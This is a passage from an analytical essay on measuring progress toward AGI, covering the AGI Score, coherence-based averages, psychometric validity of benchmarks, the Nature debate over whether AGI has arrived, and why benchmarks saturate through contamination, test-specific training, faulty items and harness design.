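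Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, raises the possibility that there will be no "aha" moment, only a long grind after which nobody can name the key insight. It also compares AI to the computer graphics of the 1980s and 1990s, when each year's films looked real until the next year's showed what had been missing, such as hair that moved properly. Later AI models could similarly reveal gaps missing from a list drawn up in 2025. Because the list of tasks is fixed, this would not delay a score of 95%, but a model with that score could still lack something important. In the 2026 essay *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd likewise guesses that even 100% would not be enough for AGI, because some abilities are hard to turn into a benchmark.

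### What newer models can do

By October 2026, a third of the time between Khoja's forecast and the end of 2028 had passed. Without a new AGI Score, the only way to check the gaps is with other tests, which don't exactly match the AGI Score's tasks.

Progress in vision at first continued much as Khoja and Hiscott had expected. A few weeks after their article, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led the centre's rankings for text and vision, and that on some tests it beat models only weeks older by ten points or more. The vision tests include navigation, intuitive physics and mental visualisation.

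Even so, Gemini 3 Pro was still well behind people on simpler visual tasks. *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*, from The Decoder, describes BabyVision, a benchmark of 22 types of task on which people score nearly 100%. Six models mostly scored between 10% and 60%. Gemini 3 Pro did best but fell short of people in every category. The researchers blame a "verbalization bottleneck", in which models turn what they see into something like language before reasoning about it, and lose information on the way. This matters for the forecast because, if the researchers are right, a fix may require a change in how models process images, which could be more than business as usual.

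More recent results are mixed and harder to interpret. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts human accuracy on part of MindCube at about 95% and in July 2026 still described frontier models as scoring far lower. Its page *SpatialViz-Bench* makes a similar comparison for a test of mental rotation and folding, on which people score about 82%, but the model results come from the original paper and leave out newer systems. The latest figures are from Scale Labs, which in October 2026 listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 55.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 53.6% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a benchmark of intuitive visual reasoning with images and video. The margins of error are about four points, so neither model is clearly ahead. Scale Labs gives no human score for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the gap between models and people is left.

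On hallucination, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes AA-Omniscience, a set of technical questions on which correct answers gain points, false answers lose points and declining to answer scores zero. Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% correctly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answered 43%. When they did not answer correctly, Gemini gave a false answer 88% of the time and Claude 58%, so Gemini answered about 40% of all questions falsely and Claude 33%. These rates cannot be compared with the 5% pass mark because SimpleQA uses different questions. They support the claim that Anthropic's models are more likely to decline to answer when they don't have the right answer, and they show that a model can give more correct answers than another and also more false ones. Both models date from late 2025, however, and their successors may do better.

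AI systems have become faster at using computers. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, compared with 75 for its predecessor, and also scored higher. This fits the prediction that ordinary engineering will solve the speed problem, though the AGI Score's own speed tests measure different skills, such as reacting to a signal. Hearing needs more improvement than the discussion of priorities might suggest. The best system on Scale Labs' test of long spoken conversations scored 60.4%, again with no human figure for comparison.

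The forecast depends most on the gap in memory, and the most striking result of 2026 is easy to misread as progress on that gap because it concerns memory only within a single task. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into a small game without instructions and has it work out the rules. Astra scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% in the standard setup, which discards that reasoning after every move. Business Standard points out that the model was the same both times. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that once a frontier model has grasped how a game works, it generally needs about as few moves as a person. So a model that can keep its reasoning learns a new game very well, which is good news for on-the-spot reasoning.

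The AGI Score's memory tests check what a model still knows days later. Todd wrote in 2026 that models could not learn from more experience than fits in their context, which he put at about a week's worth. He expected GPT-5.4, with suitable software around it, to do better than GPT-5 on memory, though he doubted it would get full marks everywhere. Nobody seems to have published a 2026 model's results on these tests.

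## What does a single number hide?

GPT-5 scored 57% with full marks in mathematics and nothing for storing new memories. A model with five or six points in every domain could also score 57%, but it would be worse at mathematics and able to remember some of what its user said last week. The total doesn't distinguish them because a high score in one ability can completely make up for a low score in another, a property called full compensability. This is a reasonable way to score a decathlon but a poor way to judge a pilot, because perfect navigation doesn't make up for being unable to see.

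Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages that allow less and less compensation. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten domain scores, each out of 100, the formula is:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

The formula raises each of the ten scores to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the scores' product. When p is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is ten divided by the sum of the scores' reciprocals. The lower p is, the more a weak domain pulls the result down, and as p heads towards minus infinity, the result approaches the weakest domain's score.

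A system with only two abilities, scored at 90 and 10, has an arithmetic mean of 50, a geometric mean of 30 and a harmonic mean of 18. A system that scores 50 on both gets 50 on all three means.

Fourati does not pick one value of p. The proposed coherence score is the average height of the curve M(p) between p = −1 and p = 1, or in symbols ½∫M(p)dp over that range. These are the published results, based on the first version of GPT-5's domain scores, which added up to 58%:

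| Kind of average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% |

On this measure, GPT-5 still scores more than three times as high as GPT-4, but it is less than a quarter of the way to AGI. A straight line through the two coherence scores rises by about 7 points a year and reaches 100% in about 2036, seven years later than the line through the ordinary totals.

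### The number that replaces a zero

GPT-5's geometric mean should be zero, because it multiplies the scores together and GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage. To prevent this, Fourati replaces every zero with 0.000001, described as roughly the smallest competence a test could detect. The resulting 16% depends on the size of that constant.

It also depends on the scale. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* defines the domain scores as running from 0 to 100, and on that scale the constant gives a geometric mean of about 10%. The published 16% fits a scale from 0 to 1, where the same constant is a hundred times larger relative to the scores. Fourati's appendix does use fractions between 0 and 1, so the main results probably do too. The accompanying text also describes GPT-5's geometric mean as near zero, which 16% is not. The slip hardly affects the coherence score, but other choices of constant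 do:

| What replaces a zero (on a scale of 0 to 100) | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-5's coherence score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001, the constant on the stated scale | 10% | 23% |
| 0.0001, which matches the published results | 16% | 24% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 26% |
| 1 | 39% | 36% |
| 10 | 50% | 49% |

None of these constants is obviously right. If the constant is meant to be the smallest competence the tests can detect, the one in the last row fits best, because the smallest step within a domain is one point out of ten.

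The last row also shows what would happen if GPT-5 gained one memory point, such as by repeating a limerick after two days' worth of other activity. Its ordinary total would rise from 58% to 59%, but its coherence score would rise from 24% to 49%, a larger gain than from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Fourati uses a similar case to argue that fixing the worst weakness brings disproportionate gains: a hypothetical successor with 30% for memory storage and no other change would have a coherence score of about 55%. But most of that increase comes from the first point, which could depend on how a grader treats saved notes, so extending a line through these scores towards 2036 is very unreliable.

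When a profile contains a zero, the coherence score also comes mostly from positive values of p, even though it covers negative ones too. The curve stays close to zero for every negative p, and that half of the range contributes less than one of GPT-5's 24 points. The score is therefore roughly half the curve's average height over positive p.

The same thing happens within individual domains. GPT-5 earned seven of the ten points for on-the-spot reasoning. Fourati recalculates that domain as a weighted geometric mean and gets 19%, mainly because GPT-5 failed the card-sorting test, which is worth one point. If it had passed, the same calculation would give 76%. Fourati concludes from drops like this that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. These drops seem to be better evidence that geometric means work poorly with pass marks, since a model can score zero despite several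 near misses.

As outside support, Fourati also notes that the coherence scores are close to results on hard reasoning benchmarks. GPT-5 Pro got about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult language tasks. This support is weak because there are so many benchmarks that almost any score would be close to a result on one of them. For example, Fourati's appendix lists GPT-5.1, a close successor of GPT-5, at 94% on one mathematics contest and 1% on another.

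The same appendix applies the method to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro has a plain average of 72% and a coherence score of 67%. The drop is small because Gemini 3 Pro scores above zero on every benchmark. This is partly because none of them tests what a model remembers days later, and the formula can't penalise a weakness that isn't measured. Fourati accepts this, and warns against reading any such percentage as progress towards AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability.

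The objection to the ordinary average still holds, but the right replacement depends on what the number is for. Suppose a company has ten kinds of task, each needing a different ability. A system that is excellent at half of them and useless at the rest can take over about half the work, so the ordinary average is a fair summary. But if every task needs all ten abilities, the same system can't do any of the work, and only its weakest ability matters. Real work lies somewhere between these two cases, and the domain scores don't show where.

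### Equal steps need not be equally hard

Whichever average is chosen, the result also depends on the weights and the units. Changing the weights alone could move GPT-5's score anywhere from 0%, if only memory storage counted, to 100%, if only mathematics did. Nobody would defend either extreme, but no measurement supports equal weights either, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth.

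Hendrycks and colleagues give arithmetic and calculus two points each within mathematics, though most adults can do the arithmetic and many would fail the calculus. The equal weights don't imply that the calculus points take a developer as long to earn as the arithmetic points.

Ordinary benchmark percentages have the same problem. Suppose one model improves from 50% to 59% on a test and another from 90% to 99%. Both gain nine points, but the first cuts its errors by less than a fifth and the second by nine tenths. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the second improvement is more than eleven times as large as the first.

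Both ways of counting are legitimate, but they lead to different forecasts. If a model's score rises by the same number of points every year, its progress is a straight line on the percentage scale but speeds up on the scale that counts halvings of the error rate. Whether progress looks steady therefore depends partly on the scale, and a forecaster who extends a straight line assumes that progress is steady on that scale and not the other.

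A geometric mean also requires a zero that means "none". For example, 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because zero on the Celsius scale is only the point where water freezes. Lowering the AGI Score's pass marks for memory until GPT-5 earned a point or two would more than triple its geometric mean without changing any of its abilities.

### Do human tests mean the same thing for machines?

All this assumes that the domain scores mean what they appear to mean. Psychologists have good reason to trust a short test of a person because people's mental abilities tend to be correlated. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that results on one perfectly predict results on the other, and 0 means that they don't help at all. In people, the broad abilities in CHC, the theory behind the AGI Score, correlate at about 0.6, so someone who does well on vocabulary and pattern puzzles will probably do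 well on tests they haven't taken.

Several groups have checked whether this holds for language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three underlying abilities best explained the results: reasoning, comprehension and "core language modeling". In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2023) analysed 591 models and found one general factor behind every test, and a narrower factor for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) compares the two studies. The average correlation between tests was 0.56 in the smaller study and 0.73 in the larger, where the general factor accounted for about 66% of the differences in results.

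Newer work has found an even stronger general factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, though from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

Models resemble people in this respect, and on these tests the pattern may be stronger in models. But this doesn't show that a few benchmarks can stand for general intelligence in a machine. If you tested children aged five to fifteen together, vocabulary would correlate with shoe size, because older children have larger vocabularies and bigger feet. Samples of models similarly mix small and large models, old and new. A bigger model trained on more text tends to do better at everything its developers care about, and that alone would produce a strong general factor.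 Ilić and Gignac ask in their title whether the pattern indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning what a system has learned, and the correlations cannot settle that.

The general factor also covers only what the benchmarks test. The six benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* cover knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. None tests whether a model remembers anything the next day, so the general factor doesn't measure the gap that matters most for the AGI Score. Adding a memory test might not help at first, because if every model scored zero, there would be no differences between models from which to calculate a correlation.

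There are exceptions even among ordinary benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* found almost no correlation (0.04) between a programming test and a test of difficult general knowledge. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found a general factor and, after accounting for it, a negative correlation between a test of common sense and a test of resistance to popular falsehoods. A model that has absorbed what people usually say may be better at predicting everyday events but worse at rejecting common misconceptions.

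A test can also measure different things in people and machines. A person who repeats a list of words backwards has to remember the list, but a language model can still read it, so the task shows little about how well the model could cope without it. The result is accurate, but calling it "working memory" implies that it measures the same ability in models as in people, which may not be true. Researchers could check whether the score predicts the same other abilities in both, but they haven't graded enough models to do this for most of the AGI Score's tasks.

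CHC is also disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to a 2019 critique by the psychologists Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who question whether the two theories it combines belong together. John Carroll's theory put general intelligence at the top of the hierarchy, while John Horn, who developed the other theory with Raymond Cattell, denied that general intelligence exists. Canivez and Youngstrom also doubt that clinicians gain much from a person's broad scores once they know the overall score. Others complain that CHC explains little, makes few testable predictions and depends too heavily on one family of tests, the Woodcock–Johnson.

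A critic of CHC could be right that psychologists make too much of human profiles, but that would not be a reason to ignore an AI system's profile. In people, the total may be the most useful number, because someone with a high total rarely has a zero in any area. GPT-5 does have a zero, so the separate scores matter more for a machine.

CHC may also leave things out. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it tends to miss anything that nearly everyone can do. For example, healthy adults all know that a cup still exists when somebody puts a box over it, so an intelligence test for adults wouldn't include this, but a machine might not know it. Hendrycks and colleagues partly deal with this by adding very simple tasks, such as noticing an impossible event in a video, but a list built from human differences is still an uncertain guide to what a machine needs.

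### The same test results and opposite verdicts

In February 2026, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), an essay by a philosopher, a linguist and two data scientists who think that AGI has already arrived. They use a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. According to Erika Johnson's account of the essay for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or abilities beyond those of people. No individual human is perfect or has mastered every subject, yet people count as generally intelligent.

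We can't look inside other people's heads, so we judge their intelligence from what they say and do. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way, and sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert performance, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think current models have reached the first two levels, and that requiring the third would disqualify almost every human.

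They answer the usual objections. People have false memories too, so hallucination doesn't rule out intelligence. Stephen Hawking could hardly move, so intelligence doesn't require a body. Slow learning doesn't count against a system, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied in *Nature* and at greater length elsewhere. Their main claim is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to sort photographs by whether they contained people. The birds could then sort new photographs correctly, but the psychologists did not conclude that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent experiment, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or mixed,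 people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently anyway.

Their best evidence comes from medical tests in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing, yet became unstable after minor changes. If a model can answer a question without the crucial information, the question doesn't test whether it can use that information, and its score is a poor guide to what will happen in a clinic. The studies date from 2025, and newer models may be steadier. The economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that is a forecast, and a small effect could come from slow adoption as easily as from limited ability.

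In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply to every possible message, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence, and asking for it isn't prejudice. He accepts that such a table might not fit in the visible universe, but his point is about what intelligence means. That point matters much less for a forecast of when machines will do most paid work, because an employer could use the table as long as it covered everything that came up.

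Daniel Story noticed that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but call it a bias towards humans when critics bring up tasks that need a body. A similar objection could be made about memory, since remembering last week is a cognitive task that nearly everyone can do, and their own definition requires them to answer it. Another commenter, David Duffy, answers by comparing language models to patients with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory. He does not think such deficits stop a person from being generally intelligent.

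If Duffy is right, a system can be an AGI despite scoring zero for memory storage, and Fourati's geometric mean, which limits how far other scores can compensate, is far too harsh. But most people with severe amnesia could not hold down an ordinary job unaided, so anyone who defines AGI by paid work should worry more about that zero.

Gary Marcus co-wrote the reply in *Nature*, which denies that success even across many benchmarks is sufficient evidence of general intelligence, but he is also one of 33 people who wrote the AGI Score paper, which treats a score of 100% as AGI. The reply cites that paper with approval. His two positions are compatible for now, because GPT-5 scored far below 100%, and because graders of the AGI Score are supposed to look for memorised answers and may change the tests. But the AGI Score is still based on a model's behaviour. If a model ever reached 100%, Marcus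 and his co-authors on the reply would have to accept it as AGI or explain what else was missing.

The two sides in *Nature* disagree very little about what current models have scored. Chen and colleagues hold that AGI has already arrived, while their critics place it in the future and hold that a higher score alone would not show that it had arrived.

### Publishing a profile instead

One response is to stop adding the scores up. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out a Google DeepMind framework that reports a cognitive profile with no overall total. Ryan Burnell also led the 2023 study that found three abilities in language models, and co-author Shane Legg suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel.

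They list ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The list draws on brain imaging, patient studies and laboratory experiments as well as psychological testing, so the gap in factor analysis described above affects it less. It also includes attention and metacognition, which have no domain in the AGI Score.

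To build a profile, evaluators would give a system a broad set of private, independently checked tasks. They would give the same tasks to a large sample of adults under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools, and then work out what percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The sample should represent adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, which is a more precise and probably less demanding standard than a "well-educated adult".

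A system that scored below the human median on any of the ten faculties would probably struggle with some real tasks, while one above the median on all ten would do at least as well as half the human sample on each. Even a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions. Burnell and colleagues want every estimate reported with its uncertainty, including uncertainty about whether a task isolates the faculty it is meant to test.

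They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because customers use the parts together and developers often don't disclose how those parts fit together. They admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. At a minimum, they would require that people in the comparison group get the same tools.

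The framework still combines many tasks into one score for each faculty, and Burnell and colleagues leave open how to calculate it. They include both knowledge of the world and memory for particular events under "memory". A model that knows a vast number of facts but remembers nothing from yesterday could get a respectable average, so their memory score might hide the gap that the AGI Score shows. Publishing separate scores for the abilities within each faculty would solve this, but it would make the table much longer.

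Percentiles are also unevenly spaced. If ability follows a bell curve, moving from the 98th to the 99th percentile takes a slightly larger improvement than moving from the 50th to the 60th. A system improving at a steady rate would therefore climb quickly past the average person and then seem to slow down, which might make it look as if its developers had run into trouble.

So far, the framework is mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues published profiles of three hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests are lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced Google's framework and launched a contest to build the missing evaluations on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

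Even a complete profile would not be enough to date the arrival of AGI. Someone who defines AGI as beating the human median on all ten faculties would have to forecast when AI will pass the median on the last of them, which depends on how closely the ten are linked. Suppose each faculty has a 90% chance of passing the median by 2030. The chance that all ten do so is only about 35% if they advance independently, but 90% if they all rise together. Existing benchmarks are strongly correlated, which favours the higher figure for abilities such as reasoning and knowledge. Researchers don't yet have the tests to check whether learning and metacognition follow the same pattern.

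## Why do benchmarks fill up before AGI arrives?

The tests that Google's framework still lacks may not stay useful for long once somebody builds them. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Scores on several of the hardest benchmarks have risen from near zero to saturation in under two years, without any agreement that AGI had arrived.

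### Three benchmarks that filled up

The ARC-AGI series tests how well a system solves puzzles it has never seen. In versions 1 and 2, each puzzle shows a few coloured grids and what they turn into, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People find this fairly easy. Two testers scored 97% and 98% on version 1's private tasks, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on the series' annual contest. Machines took years to get close. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports a best score of 20% in 2020, about 34% in early 2024 and 55.5% in a contest later that year.

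ARC Prize (2025) launched version 2 of its benchmark in March of that year, when ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning models scored in single digits. The best score was about 3% in May. By December, ARC Prize had verified a score of 37.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the model of that name, reported a score of 95%.

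Version 3, which replaces the grids with small games, came out in March 2026. ARC Prize (2026) announced that people scored 100% and frontier AI scored 0.26%, later revised to 0.5%. Six months later, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. That October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest model. Epoch later corrected the set, and Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September 2026.

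SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the relevant code, then runs tests to check the model's fix. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that human developers had screened, and its GPT-4o model solved about 33% of them. Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% in November 2025. In 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for both Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, after audits found faulty tests.

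| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 20% (2020) | 98.5% (September 2026) | About 6 years |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (May 2025) | 95% (September 2026) | 16 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | 33% (August 2024) | 81% (November 2025) | 15 months |

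Benchmarks fill up in large part because models get better. But a score can also diverge from the ability it is supposed to measure in at least five ways, most of which make a benchmark fill up sooner.

### When the model has seen the answers

The clearest recent evidence of possible contamination comes from computer security. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. Descriptions of old flaws are widely available online, and OpenAI worried that the models' training data might have included some of them, so it built a second test from flaws found between June and August 2026. On the second test, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%.

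Newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so contamination may not explain the whole 61-point drop. Still, anyone who relied on the original test would have wrongly concluded that Astra could attack almost anything and was only modestly better than Sol. On fresh problems, Astra succeeded seven times as often as Sol.

The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. ARC Prize reports record scores only on tasks it hasn't published. FrontierMath's questions are private too, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions. Epoch held back the other 20. Critics could reasonably suspect that this access gave OpenAI's models an advantage. In Epoch's 2025 results, however, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems OpenAI couldn't see and three of the 28 it could, over two runs. Cheating would have produced the opposite pattern, though the numbers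 are small and GPT-5 Pro came out long before Astra.

### Practising for the test

Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training a model on thousands of similar ones. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which researchers trained a tiny model from scratch only on ARC puzzles. The model has 75 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have billions or more. It solved about 76% of version 1's public test tasks, and training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single chip.

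This model can only solve grid puzzles, so nobody would call it a step towards AGI, and it solved only about 17% of the harder puzzles in version 2. Case and Danger go further and use no neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program searches for short rules that explain the examples, and it solves 13.3% of version 2's public test tasks for a few thousandths of a cent per task.

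The same score can mean different things depending on how a system was prepared for the test. A score of 76% on ARC-AGI-1 is decent evidence that a general-purpose language model can handle unfamiliar problems, provided it had no special preparation. If the system was built for ARC, the same score is evidence that the puzzles have a structure that a clever designer can exploit. The large laboratories' models are somewhere between these two cases, and outsiders can't tell where because they can't see the training data.

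Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* mentions that laboratories use standardised evaluations to train and optimise models. Laboratories don't hide this, and it isn't dishonest. Customers benefit if the test resembles the job. But optimising for a test raises the score faster than it raises general ability.

One way to check is to change the test. In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 97.5% on version 1 of ARC-AGI, 92.5% on version 2 and 7.8% on version 3. A large part of the drop on version 3 had a cause discussed below, though some of it may be because the model's skill with grids carried over poorly to games.

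### Faulty questions

In June 2026, Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 (Digital Applied, 2026), together about 42% of the benchmark. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed much the same, which suggests that correct answers had been marked wrong in the old version.

This matters for a trend because the early scores come from the faulty set and the late ones from the corrected set. We can put a rough limit on the effect. If 42% of the Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right in July 2025, a model that scored 5% on the whole set would have scored about 9% on the sound problems. The correction might therefore explain only four points of a 93-point rise.

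Faulty questions usually lower scores, so they should delay saturation. They also limit the score a model can reach without having seen the answers. If a tenth of the answers in a maths benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect mathematician gets 90%, and a model that gets 97% has probably seen the key. Similarly, a software test may reject a good repair because it requires a function name that the bug report never mentioned, and a model that passes may have memorised the original repair. Near the top of a faulty benchmark, a gain of a few points can therefore be a sign of contamination rather than skill.

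### Tasks that a computer can mark

A computer can also mark every answer on these benchmarks by checking whether the grid matches, the number is right, or the repaired program passes its tests. Benchmark makers like such tasks because marking them takes little effort and leaves little room for dispute. Developers like them because a model can practise on them millions of times with instant feedback. The abilities that are easiest to test are therefore also the easiest to train, so a benchmark built from them will tend to fill up before models can do the rest of what people do.

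Results on messier work fit this. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. Both figures come from the same announcement as the 97.6% in mathematics. Percentages on different tests aren't comparable, and strict grading can make any task look hard. But a forecaster who saw only FrontierMath and ARC-AGI would think almost nothing was left to do.

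Some of these scores also overstate what the models can do, because they include partial credit for unfinished tasks. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a November 2026 test in which nine language models controlled a simulated robot. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 out of 100. The models did better at playing a toy piano than at doing laundry, where none of them got a single item into the washing machine.

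But the messier tests are filling up too. On AutomationBench, Astra more than doubled the 18.1% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On the robot test, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 25 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which had scored 46.1 less than three months earlier. Progress on Agents' Last Exam looks slower. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra leads GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a measure that allows partial credit.

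Laboratories are also finding ways to grade work that used to have no answer key. For its test of everyday tasks, OpenAI asked about 100 ChatGPT users to describe things they wanted done, such as finding a kindergarten after a move, and to write criteria for a good result. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, scored 49.3% and Astra scored 80%. With written criteria, a messy task becomes much more like an exam, and developers can train for it. Models may take longest to master work for which nobody can write good criteria, and no benchmark will measure how much of that work is left.

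### One model, one day, two scores

A model can't play a game or repair a program by itself. It needs software, called a harness, that shows it the task, passes on its actions and controls what it remembers. On ARC-AGI-3, the harness affected scores more than almost anything about the model.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the standard harness discards a model's reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore see its past moves and some brief notes, but not its reasons for making them. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also began to drop the oldest moves. As a result, the model repeatedly had to work out the game from an incomplete record.

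OpenAI changed both settings. In its own harness, the model keeps its reasoning and summarises the record when it gets too long, instead of losing the beginning. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

When Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The "Provider Adapter" harness below has the memory features that OpenAI designed for its models. The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

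| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With good memory and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than with maximum reasoning and poor memory. That setup was also cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7%.

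ARC Prize thinks the two harnesses used to test Astra measure different things. The standard one gives every company's model the same plain interface, so it's the fair way to compare them, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other shows what a model can do with the features its maker built for it. The 99.9% score seems more relevant for comparing Astra with people on memory-dependent tasks like these, because the human players could also remember their thoughts from one move to the next.

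When measuring a trend, the choice of harness matters less than using the same one throughout. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the most widely shared comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used scores from different harnesses. TNW admits that it had published the comparison itself. OpenAI's launch table also puts the two scores side by side and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote. The mixed comparison shows a gain of 92 points, while the gain in the standard harness was 55 points, from 7.8% to 62.7%. That is still enormous, but a trend line based on the mixed scores would count a change of software as a gain in intelligence.

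A harness can contain a lot of intelligence of its own. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists systems that outsiders built for the public games in May 2026, when the labs' models were scoring under 1% on the official test. One system scored 63.1%. Another scored 38.1% using six agents with fixed roles that share files and build a working model of the game. ARC Prize had already built a harness with as much human intelligence in it as possible, which scored 95.3%.

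That last number mostly reflects the work of the people who wrote the harness, not the model's ability. OpenAI's two settings, however, contain no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses similar ones in its products. It is fair to credit Astra with most of the 99.9%, as we would credit a student who was allowed to keep her notes.

The same thing happens outside games. Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment in which Astra controlled physical robot arms and had to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts. Researchers then gave it better control software without changing the model, and it succeeded in all ten attempts, taking about a quarter of the time.

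### Low scores mislead people too

Sceptics have done at least as badly. In May 2026, the headline of Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* presented ARC-AGI-3 as the proof, because no model from a large laboratory had reached 1%. Four months later, Astra reached 62.7%. ARC Prize, which built the test, was also surprised. It had expected that even when AI systems solved the games, they would need many more moves than a person. With its memory intact, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

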